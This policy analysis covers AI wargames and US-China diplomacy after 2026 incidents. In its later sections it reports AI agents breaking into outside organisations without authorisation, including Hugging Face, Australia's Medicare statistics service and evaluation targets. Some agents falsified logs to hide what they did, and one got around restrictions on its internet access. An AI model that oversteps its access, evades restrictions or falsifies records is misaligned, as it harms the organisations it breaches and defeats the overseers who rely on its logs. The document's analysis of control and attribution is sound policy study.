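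The advice also depended on how much time the players thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who believed that the first country to reach it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might help American developers but make relations with China less stable. The players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last, and whether the claims of China and the American company were true.

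Acceleration was also easier to carry out quickly. Players often recommended investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The United States could begin all of this alone, whereas an entente requires China's agreement and a way to check that both sides comply. Officials facing a short deadline are therefore more likely to choose racing, even if they would prefer an entente given time to negotiate one.

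### What happens when somebody plays China

Nobody played the Chinese government in Robot Insurgency, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have answered an American call. Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of exercises at Oxford and Cambridge, does have a Chinese team. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

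Some teams play the American and Chinese governments, and others play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen that turn, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, another roll determines whether it is safe.

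The facilitators do not count how many games ended in disaster, but they describe several common ways races went wrong. Governments often began negotiating only near the end, and these talks usually failed. When they did reach a hurried agreement, someone often broke it, which led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. In "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman expect of a rival facing permanent defeat. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

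No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. The players had good reason to know the danger, since at least 39 of the 43 groups included people with expert knowledge of AI. Some teams paused earlier, before anyone had reached the final stage, and those games often ended better. This fits the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which restraint is easier while AGI still seems far away.

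The rules make a close race dangerous. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI in the same final turn, and each then has to roll for safety. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 80 per cent if one team deploys, but only 51 per cent if three do. The designers chose this rule, so the games are not evidence that real systems would carry separate risks. They are better evidence of how players behaved when they knew about such a risk.

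Harm from AI played a small part in starting cooperation. New AI products in the game bring "concerns", harmful side effects that the teams can try to reduce. Governments usually dealt with problems from the previous generation of AI while companies were already building the next one. In a typical example, the global stability score fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of unaddressed concerns. None of the twelve recurring patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify involves an accident that leads the two governments to an agreement.

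This only partly tests the hopeful view, because most of the concerns are side effects such as disinformation or job losses, and few resemble a sudden disaster. The facilitators suggest that complacent governments might return to the issue only after a warning shot, but they also say that governments that wait for one may find advanced AI difficult to control.

They think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and signing treaties with strict verification. They also came to believe that each side must promise to leave the other's system of government alone if it wins. A credible promise would lower W, so it could make restraint more attractive even without an accident. But it would be very hard to enforce, because the winner could break it once nobody was strong enough to stop it.

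The games are better evidence of what Western players expect of China than of how China would behave. Twenty-one of the 43 took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and most players came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and training courses, not governments. Players generally portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, but real Chinese officials might not behave that way. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the study, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Their recollections are useful for finding patterns, but not for estimating how often a real race would end in war.

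### A machine out of control or a rival's machine

Robot Insurgency provides the clearest evidence that players' responses to an attack depend on who they think is behind it. In the first turn, the players within each group discussed a single attack, and only the suspected culprit varied. They considered military action when they suspected China, but wanted China's help when they suspected a machine acting alone. The table compares these reactions with those to a Chinese programme and those in a European exercise in which criminals misused a model that the players' own government had supported.

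| Exercise | Source of the shock | Reaction to rival states | Reaction to AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, first turn | Unknown attacker | Military moves or cooperation, depending on the suspect | Some wanted AI for defence |
| Robot Insurgency, second turn | AI agents out of control | Cooperation with China, alongside deterrence | Some wanted AI for defence |
| Two Moonshots | Chinese AGI programme, then an American breakthrough | Divided between countering China and an entente | Often acceleration, though some would give up part of the lead |
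| European exercises | Criminals using a national company's model | Divided over sharing information with potential adversaries | Reluctance to act against the company |

The source of a crisis only partly determined how players responded. Some players in Two Moonshots wanted an understanding with China even though a Chinese programme had caused the alarm, and the players in Robot Insurgency still wanted to deter China after learning that it had not ordered the attack. Players' existing beliefs about the danger and the potential gains still influenced them.

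Cooperating against a runaway AI is also much easier than restraining AI development. If hostile agents are spreading through every network, each government wants to lock down its own systems whatever the other does, and gains more if the other does the same, which is close to a harmony game. Neither has to give up a chance of winning the race, so American officials who want Chinese help in the emergency may still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

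RAND also told its players the cause after a week. After a real attack, officials might spend months where the players were in the first turn, considering military options while China was still a suspect. They might never get an answer that both governments accept, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 showed. The players understood this difficulty and asked for better ways to find out who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was accidental.

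An AI system that is out of control could also be recognisably Chinese, which would give the American players reasons both to cooperate with Beijing and to blame it. Robot Insurgency does not test this case separately, because its second turn focuses on the agents themselves, not on a country that lost control of them. This is probably the most important case to test, since a real AI system would usually have an identifiable developer.

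*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another RAND scenario, Viral Uplift, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 participants in the ten exercises debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states that might misuse them. But their highest priority was better disease surveillance and earlier warning, which would help with the next outbreak without slowing the race.

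The European exercises suggest that a government may also protect its own AI model. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to simulated attacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding. To act against the developer, the officials would have had to admit their government's mistake and harm a company it considered strategically important. A second model with the same abilities and few safeguards then became available for anyone to download, so restricting FlowGPT alone could no longer stop the attacks.

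The officials saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements. But they found international negotiations too slow to help during it, which supports Chatham House's case for drafting agreements beforehand.

### What the designers decide in advance

RAND expects American AI policy to develop mainly through crises, so in its exercises it asks players how to respond to one. It deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency and changed the scenario slightly between runs. It plans to compare more runs before judging which policies are best. The findings from Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift come from 20 simulations, but RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds, and the others could strengthen or contradict these findings.

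A written scenario gives its designers even more control. geopolitic.ro (2025) describes "The Corked Bottle", one of eight futures in a RAND report, in which a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. Its designers chose the halt, so the scenario illustrates the hopeful view but provides no evidence for it.

Designers can also frame an exercise in a way that leaves out restraint. In August 2026 the American think tank CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on how Washington could prevent China from building AGI, and when it should intervene. It also advised the government to prepare to steal the technology if China got it first, and to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels. Players who are asked how to stop China will spend most of their time on ways to do so. To test whether an accident could lead to mutual restraint, designers would need a team that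 played Beijing, preferably with people who had worked in the Chinese government. They would also need a further turn, set months after the emergency, in which both sides decided whether to resume the race.

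## How Washington and Beijing responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set one up, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers without anyone ordering it. The agreement looks like early support for the hopeful view, but that depends on what the governments promised and whether the incidents led them to agree.

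### What the agents did

The biggest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. VOA, an American government broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. OpenAI says it concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

A month earlier, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, and Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

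Like the attack on Hugging Face, the other breaches were unintended and did no serious public harm, so they were accidents but not major ones. Agents inside a government health service could have done far more damage, but nobody has shown that any of the incidents came close enough to catastrophe to count as a near-miss. As an American ally, Australia had less reason than a rival state to mistake the intrusion for an attack.

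The incidents revealed more about the control of AI agents than their limited damage suggests. Falsifying logs is a step towards the kind of evasion that would sway the sceptics in Tetlock's study more than a deadly disaster would. The falsified logs also make it less likely that a developer's records could quickly settle who or what caused an AI accident, a hope raised by the dispute over COVID-19. A government that wanted to prove its innocence would have to show that its agents had not altered the evidence.

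### The companies and the White House

Developers reacted before governments did. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause further training and testing of its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October.

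OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the pause mainly reflected a narrow lesson about its own safeguards. Amodei's September essay and a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", went further, calling for slower progress across the industry. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development and work towards international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step a company could take alone without falling far behind, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

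President Trump did not want to slow AI development. Before his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Four days after the summit, he signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors.

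Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue with other countries but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Some members of Congress want much stricter measures. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, though she was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer and not to the break-ins.

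### What Beijing said

China's announcements about the talks did not mention the incidents. The Commerce Ministry said on September 24 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, announced the new dialogue and a channel for "AI-related incidents" without referring to any past ones. On September 28 Xinhua quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who argued that further talks would help AI benefit people widely and help build a stable relationship with the United States. He also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

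Beijing could have blamed the United States for the incidents, since the agents belonged to American companies. Chinese officials had blamed the US Army for COVID-19 in 2020 without any evidence. But Xi was on a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and his government had reasons to avoid a quarrel. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of how worried Chinese leaders were. State media were less polite, and the Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal.

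Xi's own remarks were general. At the White House, he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. A leader could say this whether he preferred mutual restraint, racing alone, or a race in which both sides took more care.

Two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, saying that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Loss of control is therefore an official concern in Beijing. However, export limits would not make Chinese laboratories more careful, and they would also keep useful technology from competitors.

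### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on getting an incident channel. The American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced the plan before the two presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published the result in a fact sheet late that night.

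The two governments described the deal in almost the same words. According to both versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference was that the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the two countries have begun negotiating about machines that surpass humans.

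Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either government could promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models.

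China's public summary did not list testing or human judgement as topics, so these may have been topics the US hoped to discuss more than ones both sides had agreed on. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no date for opening the channel and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

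### What would trigger an alert

Neither government has defined an incident. VOA asked several specialists what might count as one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. The table compares the summer's best-documented cases against these two tests and the one in the American proposal.

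| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare service |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Yes, since the company is based in New York | No, since Australia is neither country |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No |
| Threat to national security | Doubtful | Doubtful |

With a high reporting threshold, the channel would probably have gone unused all summer. It would be useful in an emergency, but it would not help either government learn from smaller accidents beforehand. A low threshold would require each government to admit many embarrassing failures.

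Governments would also choose which accidents to report. An alert is worthwhile for the government that sends it if

chance of discovery × chance of being mistaken for an attack × cost of retaliation > cost of admitting the accident

This assumes that the rival believes the alert. Suppose that retaliation would do Washington 20 units of harm and admitting the accident would do 1. If an American agent is loose in a Chinese power company, Beijing might have a 60 per cent chance of finding it and, if it did, a 30 per cent chance of taking it for an attack. The expected harm from silence is then 3.6 units, so Washington should call. If the agent escaped its controls but never left an American laboratory, those chances might be 2 per cent and 10 per cent. The expected harm from silence is then only 0.04 units, less than the harm from admitting the accident, so Washington says nothing.

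The channel therefore suits accidents that cross a border, where a warning protects the sender as well as the receiver. Like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, it requires little trust. But an accident inside a closed laboratory may reveal the most about the danger of the race, and neither side has much reason to disclose one.

An alert also has to mean the same thing to both governments. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for alerting each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

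### Who would run the channel

Bessent and He led the first dialogue, but neither government has announced who would staff the channel. Triolo thinks it would need technical specialists, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that a warning should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects the control of nuclear weapons or something similarly critical. The people receiving an AI alert would first have to work out whether there was a crisis, whereas the leaders connected by the 1963 hotline already knew they were in one.

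Officials also cannot pass on a warning they have not received. Triolo says each country needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The White House accord is voluntary, so it cannot impose this requirement. Even a company that promptly reported everything it knew might not identify the cause quickly. OpenAI took about a week after the July attack to establish that its own agents were probably behind it, and in that time a frightened government could have accused somebody else.

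Both governments would also have secrets to protect. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how it handles sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals little.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements and insisted that it does not affect the competition for AI supremacy (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

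No written statement from the talks includes the promise. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. The report also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The promise Bessent described covers far more operations than that agreement but is much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it.

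This is the closest the talks have come to mutual restraint, but it limits how armies use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Commanders would also be tempted to break it, because leaving a person out of the decision may save seconds and nobody outside the command post can check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

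*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, says that the next AI dialogue was set for November 27 and that both governments had confirmed it. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The specialists VOA interviewed had modest hopes for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was for each country to discuss how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

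### Did the incidents bring about the talks?

The timing suggests that the incidents helped bring about the agreement between Washington and Beijing on an incident channel. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, the developers' pauses and calls for regulation followed in August and September, and the two governments agreed on the channel at the end of September. The channel's design is also consistent with this explanation, since Washington asked for warnings about accidents with each side's models, which a government might want after learning that a company had lost track of several hundred agents.

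But the United States and China had discussed AI risk before that summer. Besides the promise about nuclear weapons, their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on the subject. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the May and September summits in 2026, without specifying which results came from which summit. If the leaders had already agreed in May to communicate better, the incidents cannot explain why they started talking, though they could still explain why the talks turned to alerts.

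The channel also resembles other steps the two governments were taking. After Xi's September visit, Beijing revealed plans for a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which was unlikely to be a response to escaped AI agents. Officials from the two defence ministries met in early November to discuss crisis communications and again later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two governments were trying to steady their relationship and might have added AI to their talks even without the summer's incidents.

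Officials' explanations do not settle whether the incidents led to the agreement. Bessent spoke of shared risks and misunderstandings, and Guo of a stable relationship. Neither explanation depends on the break-ins, though both men had reasons not to dwell on American failures. Most likely, better relations made an agreement possible, and the incidents made an alert channel an obvious thing to agree on.

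### Have the two governments' preferences changed?

The September agreement does not support the stronger claim that the incidents moved the two states towards an assurance game. A state in such a game has a reason to offer to slow down if its rival does, and the agreement contains no such offer. If Trump was right that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, the game was closer to deadlock.

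Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen fit this interpretation. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. This is the argument for a careful winner, but Bessent applied it to deliberate misuse by the rival's side, whereas the summer's accidents had involved American agents.

The United States also tightened its controls on chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes the rule as intended to hinder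 China's training of the most advanced models. Beijing warned of countermeasures but took none immediately.

China did not slow down either. In early December, an official at its industry ministry valued the country's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 180 billion dollars) and promised continued support for breakthroughs in chips and algorithms, according to *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, a report by Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber.

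None of this proves that the incidents made the race worse. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* links the chip rule to the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections and to reports that Nvidia's chief executive had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Both strengthened politicians who wanted a harder line on China. China also began investing in AI long before the summer.

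Continued racing does not prove that preferences stayed the same either. Leaders' stated wishes are better evidence, and leaders in Washington say they want to keep the lead. Beijing's wishes are harder to read. Xi has repeatedly called for human control, which is compatible with wanting restraint, but he has not publicly tied those calls to a limit that China would accept.

Accidents this small were unlikely to push either government past the thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States leads in AI while China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the danger. That would require them to use the channel for more than emergencies,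 and by early December neither had announced when it would open.
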